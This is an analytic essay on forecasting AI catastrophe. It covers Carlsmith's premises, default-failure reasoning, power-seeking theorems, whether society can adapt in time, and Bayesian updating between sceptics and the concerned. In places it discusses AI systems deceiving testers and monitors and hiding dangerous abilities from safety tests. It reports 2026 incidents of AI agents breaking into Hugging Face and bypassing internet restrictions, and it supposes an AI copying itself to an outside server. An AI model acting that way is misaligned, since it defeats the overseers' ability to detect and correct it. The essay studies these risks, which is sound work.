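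A forecaster who estimates the later steps in a chain without assuming that the earlier ones happened can get the overall probability badly wrong. Suppose catastrophe requires six steps, and the forecaster considers two worlds equally likely: one where companies and governments handle AI badly and each step has a 90% chance, and one where they handle it well and each step has a 30% chance. The forecaster will give any single step 60%, and multiplying six of those gives 4.7%. The correct answer is 27%, the average of 53% in the bad world and less than 0.1% in the good one. After watching five of the steps happen, the forecaster should be nearly certain of living in the bad world and should put the sixth at about 90%.

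Still, the Trump example is weaker than it looks. If Silver had foreseen the markets' combined 75% for the last two stages, his forecast would have risen from 1.6% to only 4.7%. Most of the improbability came from the earlier stages, and Arbital concedes that a low forecast in 2015 might have been reasonable.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, and Carlsmith knew that it could mislead. He conditioned each premise on the ones before it, and he warned readers that this is hard to do and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. In a reply to comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that not breaking a claim into parts can hide how many things it requires. As a check, he reworked the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. That is only mildly reassuring, because he was already used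 to thinking in terms of the original six.

The number of steps in the argument depends partly on who lists them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same ground as Carlsmith but lists separately the claim that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use. A reader who gives that claim 70% and doesn't raise the other figures lowers the total by 30% just by using a different list.

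*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* applies the same reasoning to lists of alternatives, where the opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone who names ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest 5% gets a 40% chance of at least one. People who are reluctant to assign 5% to every step of a chain may also be reluctant to assign 0.1% to every item on a list of dangers.

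Yudkowsky recommends not using the method at all. But someone who only states a probability, such as 5% or 80%, gives others nothing to check. Carlsmith's premises at least let people find where they disagree. His *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes how the forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to go through the premises one by one. The multiple-stage fallacy is a good reason to recheck whether the conditional probabilities should be higher, but it can't show how much higher.

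### Is safety or disaster the default?

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, was one of the five people whose change of mind mattered so much to the concerned group in the 2023 project. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he calls the report clear and well-reasoned, but he put the risk at about 77% or more. He thinks Carlsmith has the argument backwards, because survival, not catastrophe, needs many things to go right.

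A participant in the 2023 project named these two ways of thinking. *Default-success reasoning* assumes that people will be fine unless a series of things goes wrong, while *default-failure reasoning* assumes that they won't be fine unless a series of things goes right. A reader in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft was using default-failure reasoning when they objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to them far too confident.

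The two camps disagree about how the premises combine, and rewording the premises can't settle that. Carlsmith also restated his argument in positive terms, as six ways in which humanity might be fine, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He was describing the same set of possible futures, so this answer had to agree with his original one.

Suppose five safeguards, such as testing before release, monitoring, security, regulation and the ability to shut a system down, each have an independent 70% chance of working. If any one of them is enough to prevent a catastrophe, all five must fail, and the risk is 0.24%. If all five are necessary, the risk is 83%. Two people can agree on how good every safeguard is and still disagree about the risk as much as the two groups in the 2023 project did.

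So it would help to know whether one safeguard is likely to work when another fails. The sceptic James, in the 2023 project, complained that AI experts "understate the merit of very good but not perfect guardrails". This view makes sense if a second guardrail will probably stop a failure that gets past the first, but less sense if the guardrails share a weakness. An AI system that can deceive its testers might also deceive the people monitoring it, in which case two safeguards give little more protection than one.

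Developers could investigate this by removing safeguards one at a time in controlled tests. They could also study accidents, much as airlines study near misses, to see how many safeguards failed and whether the last one held by design or by luck. The results would apply mainly to the systems studied, and people who expect failure by default think the trouble will come from much more capable ones.

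The length of time matters too. If overlapping safeguards keep the annual risk down to 0.2%, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of a catastrophe within 75 years is 14%, because humanity has to succeed every year to avoid one. Someone can therefore be a default-success reasoner about any given year and still be rather worried about the century.

### Words that change meaning on the way

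A long argument can be trustworthy. Mathematicians accept proofs hundreds of pages long because other mathematicians can check each line. Arguments about future AI can't be checked this way, and their key words may change meaning between steps.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this has happened to "power-seeking". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes three claims that people tend to confuse. The first is that power would help with many different goals, which few would deny. The second, stronger claim is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the third, which is much stronger still, that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about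 other people, fairness and the law.

The meaning of "misaligned" can shift in the same way. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned in the sense that it has a goal nobody wanted. It is easy to believe that developers will build systems like that, but it doesn't follow that they will build ones willing to overthrow humanity to achieve a goal.

The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make part of the argument precise with a theorem published in 2021. In Thorstad's illustration of it, an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, each leading to further outcomes. The agent assigns a value to each outcome, including shutdown. Because the rooms lead to more outcomes than shutdown does, most ways of shuffling these values put the highest one on an outcome reached through a room, so the agent avoids shutdown.

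Thorstad replies that this describes what an agent would do with other values, which reveals little about what it will do with its own. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the things he could do to her greatly increases the number of ways of shuffling his values that favour crime, but doesn't make him more dangerous. He also imagines adding a large "Dreamland" to the model, which the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. The same counting suggests that most agents would go there. So either the danger has an absurdly easy fix or counting outcomes is a poor guide to behaviour.

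This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as evidence of catastrophe. It is weaker against Carlsmith's argument, because he defined his third premise by how systems would behave and gave a separate probability to the step from serious damage to complete disempowerment. Thorstad's comparison with himself also assumes that training will shape an AI's values about as reliably as a decent upbringing shapes a person's. Carlsmith disputes something close to this in his third premise.

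Thorstad's evidence on that point is thin. He asked GPT-4o, already an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can identify the right answer. But as Thorstad notes, a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to admit it, so a reassuring answer in conversation can't rule much out. He claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, so a person could agree with him and still think such power-seeking fairly likely.

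### Refusing to be argued into things

Some people decline to follow long chains of reasoning at all, and there is a respectable case for doing so. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) argues that it is often sensible not to believe arguments, even convincing ones. He had read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history and found it convincing, then found the critics convincing, then the replies to the critics, and so on. He concluded that in a field he knew little about, his feeling of being convinced was nearly worthless, and that he did better to stay with the conventional view.

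Suppose a reader finds 90% of sound arguments convincing, but also 80% of unsound ones. If the reader initially gives an argument a 1% chance of being sound, finding it convincing should raise that only to about 1.1%.

The record of long arguments made in loose terms gives some reason to distrust them. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich argued from population growth and limited farmland that famines would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s. Each step sounded plausible, but farmers raised their yields and famines on that scale never came. Still, it is easy to pick examples that fit, so a fair test would need a list of such arguments compiled by someone who didn't know how they turned out.

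A rule of refusing every such argument would also exclude the true ones. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard reasoned that a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous energy and might make a bomb possible. He didn't know which element would sustain the reaction, and nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Someone who ignored all strange warnings of this kind would usually have been right, but would have dismissed Szilard, whose warning mattered most, along with the cranks. Alexander didn't propose such a sweeping rule. He still trusted his own reasoning on most subjects and refused only notoriously deceptive arguments in fields where he knew little.

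That exception is hard to apply to the 2023 sceptics, because they knew the subject well. Their indifference to a theoretical solution to alignment looks like distrust of theory, but some may have distrusted the judges more. Rosenberg and colleagues had specified that experts chosen by the concerned team would decide whether the solution counted.

The concerned participants gave theory substantial weight. One question was about a language model that would never describe violence, as shown by both hostile testing and "robust theoretical reasoning". Their median forecast of catastrophe would have fallen from 25% to 8% if someone built such a model by 2030. Several participants said the theoretical part was what mattered, because it would mean that researchers understood how these models work.

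Sceptics' belief that AI will stay under control also depends on a long argument. Developers must notice dangerous behaviour, fix it instead of teaching the system to hide it, keep the fix working as the system becomes more capable, and persuade or force their competitors to do the same. Sceptics may find these steps familiar because people have controlled earlier technologies, but they must also assume that AI is similar enough for that record to apply, which is uncertain.

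### When the argument itself may be wrong

Most people give an argument some weight without fully trusting it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to do this for reports on very unlikely disasters, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. A report's estimate of one in a billion is the risk given that its argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is unsound, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if so. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

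Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get between 1% and 2% of drug doses wrong, even though an error can kill. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculations. Carlsmith's calculation is simple, so almost all the doubt is about the theory that capable agents tend to seek power and the six-premise model that applies it to AI.

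The same formula can describe how much someone trusts the case for AI risk:

P = t × p + (1 − t) × b

Here t is the person's trust in the argument, meaning the probability that it is sound, and p is the risk if it is sound. The fallback estimate, b, is the risk the person would assume if the argument were worthless, perhaps taken from past cases. If p is 50%, b is 0.1% and t is 40%, the estimated risk is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 0.1%, or about 20%, which matches the concerned group's final median.

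To reach the sceptics' 0.12%, trust has to fall to about 0.04%, the same one in 2,500 that these two figures allowed for the species comparison. Judgements about whether an abstract argument is sound would then have to be far more reliable than a hospital's arithmetic. A few people may be that confident, but the 2023 sceptics probably weren't, so the gap between the groups probably doesn't come from trust alone.

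Ord and colleagues designed the method for tiny risks, where a small chance of error in the argument can outweigh the published figure. When an argument gives a moderate risk, a small chance of error might only change 10% to 10.001%. For AI the chance of error is large, so trust in the argument does matter, but a sceptic can reach 0.12% much more easily by also disputing one of the other numbers.

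| Risk if the argument is sound | Fallback estimate | Trust needed to reach 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 11% |
| 0.2% | 0.01% | 58% |

Claire's complaint about the many improbable steps belongs in the first column because she was disputing the steps themselves. A sceptic like her can accept the structure of Carlsmith's argument, and have no special distrust of abstract reasoning, but still give most of his premises much lower probabilities than he does.

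Carlsmith's 5% already allows for the chance that each premise is false, so someone who cuts it to 1% because the premises are uncertain counts the same doubt twice. Any further discount should cover only what his probabilities leave out, such as a misleading choice of premises or a word used in two senses. The fallback estimate, used if his argument fails, should include routes to catastrophe that he didn't list, so finding a flaw in the argument could in principle raise the overall estimate.

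The formula applies to reassuring arguments too. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that AI will stay controllable. The sceptic would put the risk at 0.01% if the argument is sound, and at 10% without it. To reach an overall estimate of 0.12%, the sceptic has to be about 98.9% sure that the argument is sound. Someone who distrusts long arguments can't easily claim that much confidence in one of them, and would have to defend a fallback estimate lower than 10%.

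A second argument can reduce the remaining doubt, but only if it could still be right if the first is wrong. The comparison with extinct mammals doesn't give Carlsmith's case much independent support, because both depend on AI systems having aims of their own. Asking each participant for t, p and b separately in a follow-up to the 2023 project would show directly how much of the gap comes from distrust of the argument.

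## Whether society will adapt in time

Someone can accept that AI systems may become dangerous and still expect people to deal with the danger. In the 2023 project, some sceptics named this as their main disagreement with the concerned group. Blake thought humans have "a far stronger collective sense of self preservation" than the concerned group seemed to believe. Rosenberg and colleagues note that none of the concerned participants named policy as their main disagreement.

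"Society will adapt" can mean that people will notice the danger, that they will be able to respond, or that they will respond in time. A smoke alarm may wake a family who have no way out, or wake them too late to escape. Similarly, evidence that people will notice AI going wrong doesn't show that they can stop it.

### Why sceptics expect people to cope

Sceptics in the project expected a lot of safety work to happen by default. One pointed out that testers, friendly hackers and hostile governments all attack any software that matters, so developers will find out about its weaknesses. Kim became more confident of regulation after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, because governments were paying attention and would care more as AI grew more powerful. James compared people to an immune system that would hunt down misbehaving AI, with help from other AI systems. Learning that an AI had done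 something bad by 2030 would therefore not by itself raise James's forecast, because the incident would also prompt people to act.

James also described a "warning paradox". James gave a low forecast partly because worried researchers were working on safety, and those researchers may have given high forecasts partly because people like James weren't worried. If so, a sceptic who persuaded the researchers not to worry would lose one reason for optimism.

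The usual objection is that competition rewards careless firms, and Narayanan and Kapoor answer it with examples from history. American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboat owners, mines and airlines all went through periods when careless firms could undercut careful ones because other people bore the cost of accidents. Those periods ended once regulators made the firms bear it. Narayanan and Kapoor find that the careful company did best in self-driving cars. Waymo took the lead, Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

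Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow deployment to give people time to adapt. They think an organisation won't let an AI system make important decisions until it has proved reliable with unimportant ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tries to steal them, its owners will switch it off long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also see little reason for countries to race each other into unsafe use. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a reactor accident mostly hurts the country that has it.

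They mainly recommend *resilience*, which means preparing to limit the damage from events nobody predicted. They sort resilience policies into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Would it help if AI became superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society generally | A free press, fair labour markets | Yes |
| Building the capacity to respond | Technical experts in government, openness from developers | Yes |
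| Direct preparation | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
| Spreading AI and its oversight widely | Openly released models, several competing regulators | It might make control harder |

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on the first three groups. They also recommend the last group, but cautiously. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* admits that even the relatively easy policies will be a huge challenge in practice. In his slides, Narayanan asks how prepared we are for catastrophic risks and answers, "We have work to do but we're on track."

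### Why the concerned expect people to fail

Riley, from the concerned group, replied that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems. Governments had responded badly to climate change even though many people believed, perhaps wrongly, that it would cause extinction. Teshi thought the leading AI companies were already reckless because they were not taking simple, available safety measures.

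Riley blamed incentives. A company that builds a dangerous system keeps most of the profit if things go well but shares the loss with everyone if they don't. Suppose its directors believe a new system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 20% chance of making them enormously rich. They may well take a gamble they would never accept on behalf of the whole world. If they also expect a rival to build the system anyway, they will see little point in holding back.

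Narayanan and Kapoor's history doesn't fully settle this, because most of the laws they describe came after many deaths. The US Congress passed a weak steamboat safety law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, after decades of boiler explosions. Congress had time to learn because each explosion did limited damage. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and they accept that regulators could be too late if people adopted AI very rapidly. Their own counterexample is social media, where companies did race each other and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove what harm a news feed has caused.

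Regulators might never get a clear warning. Ume, who put the risk at 60%, would have cut it to 3% if METR's tests had found dangerous abilities in AI systems by 2030. Ume reasoned that a hostile system with those abilities would probably be clever enough to hide them, so a system that openly displayed them would most likely be on our side. If Ume is right, safety tests may miss the systems they are meant to catch.

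Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can look inside an AI system and use other AI systems to catch it lying, which nobody can do with a human suspect. But Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the value of looking inside depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in understanding it. Companies could do this work, but Riley doubts whether they will.

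A sceptic can expect weak safeguards and still think the risk is low. In a call with Wesley, from the concerned group, Blake said that existing safeguards looked insufficient and guessed that future ones would be "haphazard and partially effective", yet put the risk at about one in a thousand. Blake thought the world was too complicated for events to follow anyone's theory. Wesley asked why complexity should make us safe, and why 99% of the surprises should be good ones. They didn't settle this, but Wesley's position seems stronger, because complexity is a reason to doubt that a half-effective response will be enough as well as to doubt any particular story of disaster.

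### Four earlier dangers

Past responses to new dangers took anything from months to decades.

| Danger | First clear sign | Main response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the ozone layer | June 1974: chemists explain how CFC gases could destroy ozone | September 1987: Montreal Protocol | 13 years |
| Y2K | September 1993: a prominent warning in the magazine *Computerworld* | January 2000: most repairs complete | 6 years |
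| Nuclear weapons | August 1945: bombing of Hiroshima | July 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 years |
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019: Wuhan reports unexplained pneumonia | December 2020: Britain approves a vaccine | 11 months |

How long society seems to take to respond to a risk depends heavily on when the count starts. The Montreal Protocol took only 28 months if the count starts in May 1985, when British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. If the count for Y2K starts with the programmer Bob Bemer's published warning in 1971, the response took nearly three decades.

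The ozone layer is the favourite example of society adapting in time. Scientists found the danger, governments agreed to phase out the gases, and the layer over Antarctica should return to its 1980 state in about forty years. But Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, thought humanity had been extremely lucky. He pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that industry could have used bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, so a catastrophic hole could have opened everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s. Nobody had thought about the problem before 1974. The phase-out was also easier because a few large companies made most of the gases and could sell substitutes.

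Y2K was easier in one important respect, because a bank that didn't repair its software would mainly have hurt itself, so no treaty was needed to make it act. Programmers knew about the fault for decades but did most of the work in the last few years, which was fine because the deadline was fixed. People who attribute the outcome to luck point to the countries that did little and had few problems anyway.

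People noticed the danger of nuclear weapons at once but couldn't agree on what to do. The United States proposed international control in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Still, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might soon have nuclear weapons, but nine have them today.

Riley read the same history as a series of narrow escapes. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the officers of a Soviet submarine apparently argued about whether to fire a nuclear torpedo, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, is often credited with preventing it. Riley also cited the story that American launch codes were set to all zeros for years, which the US Air Force has denied. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even with a 10% chance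 of war in every decade, there would have been a 43% chance of getting through eight decades without one.

Covid-19 showed that a society can notice a threat quickly and still act late. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome within two weeks of the first report, and Moderna designed its vaccine two days later, but Britain didn't lock down until 23 March. Infections were doubling roughly every three days by then, so each week of delay multiplied them by about five. Britain's public inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have roughly halved deaths in England's first wave.

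Eleven months was a record for a new vaccine, but the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. The world was lucky here too, because the virus killed about 1% or fewer of the people it infected, and researchers had already spent years on related viruses and on the technique behind the vaccine. Taiwan's success looks more like skill. After suffering from SARS in 2003, it began checking passengers from Wuhan on the day of the first report, and it recorded seven Covid deaths in all of 2020.

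### The time available and the time needed

The four cases differ most in how long people had between the first clear sign of danger and irreversible harm. People adapt successfully if they can respond within this window. For the ozone layer, the window was decades long, so a response that took 13 years was fast enough. A country that wanted to keep Covid out had a few weeks, and most countries missed the window although they were working faster than they ever had.

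The time people would have to respond to a dangerous AI ability depends on how fast it grows and how early they notice it. Suppose, for illustration, that the ability has to grow a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, between the first clear sign and the point of no return. If it doubles every year, people have more than six years, about as long as they had for Y2K after the 1993 warning. If it doubles every four months, they have about 27 months, slightly less than the time from the discovery of the ozone hole to the treaty. At that faster rate, they have 13 months if the system hides its ability until it has grown tenfold.

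Both camps could accept this arithmetic. Sceptics expect society to have a long time to adapt, since they think harm comes from deployment and deployment is slow. People who are more worried think AI could speed up its own development and shorten that time. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for the opposite reason, which is that AI isn't normal and slowing down work on defences would therefore be too risky.

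People can also shorten the response by starting before the sign appears, as Taiwan did. This is the best argument for resilience, and it doesn't require agreement on how long the window is. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn HAL, their project for testing AI systems, into an early warning system that shows when AI agents become capable of transforming particular fields. That would help people notice those capabilities, but it wouldn't help much if a system concealed what it could do, or if a government saw the warning and did nothing.

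### Would a disaster help?

A *warning shot* is a harmful but limited AI incident that could alert society to a larger danger. The 2023 participants considered this possibility when they answered the question about two increasingly deadly AI incidents. In the ten-minute version, six of the eight concerned participants who answered would have become more worried. In the one-hour version, only three of the seven who answered would have, and the concerned group's median forecast would have fallen from 28.4% to 17%.

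With so few people, a single change of mind could have reversed the result, so it is poor evidence about what warning shots would do, but it does show how finely balanced the question is. Deadly incidents would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but they might also frighten people into acting. If a forecaster sees a 40% chance that AI will be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 60% chance that society would fail to stop it if so, the overall risk is 24%. The incidents might raise the 40% to 80%. If they also prompt governments to act and cut the chance of failure to 20%, the risk falls to 16%. If they cut it only to 50%, the risk rises to 40%.

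A person might put the risk at 28.4%, give the incidents a 5% chance, and expect to lower their estimate to 17% if the incidents occurred. They would then have to raise it to 29% if the incidents didn't occur, so years without a disaster should make them slightly more worried.

Eight of the eleven sceptics, by contrast, said the incidents would make them more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that the sceptics expected AI to do little serious harm by 2030 and society to respond well to early signs of it, so two escalating disasters would show they were wrong on both counts.

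The public and political reaction to AI in the spring of 2023 led three concerned participants to lower their forecasts. One went from 60% to 30%, citing a shift in public opinion that made countries more likely to coordinate or slow down. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk even more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had barely featured in the original forecast. All three changed their minds about society without any disaster, but they were reacting to attention and public statements at a time when few binding rules existed.

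### The response in 2026

The 2023 participants also gave forecasts for several possible responses to AI by 2030. Each figure here is a separate median.

| Response by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, concerned | Concerned group's risk if it happens | Concerned group's risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 3% | 5% | 9% | 21.8% |
| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 15% | 25% | 17% | 22.2% |
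| US policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy | 15% | 65% | 20% | 22.9% |

The sceptics trusted society to respond, but they thought all three responses less likely than the concerned group did. This is consistent with their claim that people would act once they needed to, because they also expected less danger by 2030.

People have had more reason to act since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

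By 25 September OpenAI had announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, which would mean OpenAI responded within five days. The Associated Press linked it to incidents earlier in the summer, which would mean OpenAI took longer. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new model.

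A sceptic can read this as evidence that society is adapting. Companies noticed that something was wrong and gave up valuable work without waiting for a disaster on the scale of the 2023 question. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, September 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

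In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for AI companies to host outside evaluators and coordinate their pace, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, since it can't coordinate an industry alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed about pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Both were in effect admitting that caution by individual companies is not enough.

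Anthropic's record supports them. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026). Events that summer showed the headline was premature. But the condition Anthropic added is close to what Riley predicted in 2023, because it lets a company keep developing whenever a rival is close behind.

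Governments have also acted, though mostly without binding rules. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which nobody can enforce in court. The same day Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but this is well short of the safety body in the 2023 question.

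Narayanan and Kapoor's own account implies that the accord is the wrong kind of response to a race. The races they describe ended when regulators penalized careless firms, which a voluntary promise doesn't do. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. Illinois has passed a law on audits, and New York's law on advanced AI takes effect in January 2027, but neither state can set rules for the whole country.

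The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A sceptic could cite this as a real penalty introduced before any catastrophe. But the European Commission had proposed the law more than five years earlier, in April 2021, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028. Five years would have been quick enough to protect the ozone layer, but if AI allows only a year or two to respond, a law like this has to be in force before the first clear sign of danger appears.

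## Why the same evidence need not bring agreement

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 can reassure someone who expects companies to react to danger, while the incidents that led to them can alarm someone who expects AI to escape control. Neither person has to be careless or biased, because both reactions are consistent with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The rule also shows how much evidence two people would need before they agreed.

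The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × (chance of E if H is true ÷ chance of E if H is false)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a medical test detects a disease in 90% of the people who have it and gives a false alarm in 9% of those who don't. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10. It raises a 50% probability of disease to 91%, but a 0.1% probability to only 1%.

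The median sceptic in the 2023 project expected to raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if METR's tests found dangerous abilities, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. Since the sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance overall, these figures imply a 10% chance of it in a world heading for catastrophe and just under 1% in any other.

Moving from the sceptics' final median of 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% means raising the odds from 0.0012 to 0.25, which takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 208. Two independent findings as strong as METR's would bring a sceptic at the median to about 11%, and a third would bring them to 55%, well above the concerned group. The most extreme sceptic, who finished at 0.0001%, would need a ratio of 250,000 to reach 20%.

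Ratios multiply like this only if the findings are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the next more likely once we know whether a catastrophe is coming. Real findings wouldn't be independent. If METR found the abilities in one company's model, another tester would probably find them in a similar model whether or not a catastrophe was coming. Suppose that, after the first finding, the second had a 90% chance if a catastrophe was coming and a 60% chance if it wasn't. Its ratio would be 1.5, and the sceptic would end up at 1.8% instead of 11%.

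A concerned participant would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/208 to reach the sceptics' figure. The development that would have reassured concerned participants most was a theoretical solution to alignment, which would have cut their median forecast from 25% to 2%, a likelihood ratio of about 1/16. Two independent results of that strength would be enough, but a solution to alignment could count as only one of them.

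Evidence can also widen the gap in percentage points between people who agree on every likelihood ratio. Both multiply their odds by the same number, so the concerned participant's odds stay 208 times the sceptic's however much evidence arrives, but the difference between their probabilities can change considerably.

| Combined likelihood ratio | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
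| 1/100 | 0.001% | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 100 | 11% | 96% | 85 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 99.96% | 8 |

Alarming evidence drives the two groups apart until it becomes overwhelming. Reassuring evidence brings them together much faster, but it is usually weak. If METR looked until 2030 and found nothing, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.9 for the median member of either group, and it would take roughly forty independent results of that strength to bring the combined ratio down to 1/100.

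### When opinions merge

With enough evidence, people who start with different beliefs can come to agree. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a strong version of this in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, sets out the conditions. Suppose two people, Ines and Omar, watch the same events for ever and update by Bayes' rule. If Ines gives some probability to everything that Omar thinks possible, Omar can be certain that their forecasts of future events will converge. If Omar does the same for Ines, both can be certain of it. Convergence here means that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event, however complicated, shrinks to zero.

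Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. Ines thinks there is a 20% chance that it is biased, and Omar thinks there is a 0.12% chance. Each head has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of bias and each tail a ratio of 0.8, so a single toss barely changes either estimate. But 159 heads in 265 tosses have a combined ratio of about 208, which raises Omar's estimate to the 20% Ines started with. After another few hundred tosses like these, both will be nearly sure that the coin is biased.

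If Omar had assigned zero probability to the biased coin, no number of tosses would have changed his mind. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) summarises the theorem as saying that rational people will agree if they are "not too opinionated" and share enough data. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes the condition as agreement about which events are possible.

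That condition is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose Ines is certain that a coin lands heads exactly 60% of the time and Omar is certain that it does so 61% of the time. Both accept that any finite run of tosses is possible, but each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency the other expects, so they never agree. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* concludes that a theory of learning needs substantive restrictions on people's initial beliefs, preferably ones based on experiments with real people.

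None of the 2023 participants put the risk of an AI catastrophe at zero, so they met the most obvious condition for their beliefs to merge, but they didn't have enough evidence. One scholar quoted in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* thought it was wrong even to ask whether beliefs had shifted, because "Scientists’ priors are not relevant for science!" That attitude is reasonable in a laboratory where researchers can keep running experiments until their starting beliefs stop mattering. People debating AI risk have limited time and no evidence comparable to 265 tosses of the same coin.

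The theorem also gives no timescale for opinions to merge. Both camps will agree about the risk of catastrophe by 2100 once that year has passed, if anyone survives.

### One incident, two readings

The coin was an easy case because Ines and Omar both knew what heads meant. Suppose instead that they each put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and then an AI system copies itself to an outside server before staff shut it down.

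Ines thinks such incidents come mainly from systems escaping control. She would have given this one a 60% chance if a catastrophe was coming and a 20% chance if it wasn't. Omar thinks truly dangerous systems will hide, so an incident that staff catch is a sign of good monitoring. He would have given it a 20% chance if a catastrophe was coming and a 50% chance if it wasn't.

| | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|
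| Risk before the incident | 10% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 0.4 |
| Risk after one incident | 25% | 4.3% |
| Risk after three such incidents | 75% | 0.7% |

They began in complete agreement, saw the same evidence and applied the same rule correctly. If each keeps their own interpretation, more incidents will only increase their disagreement.

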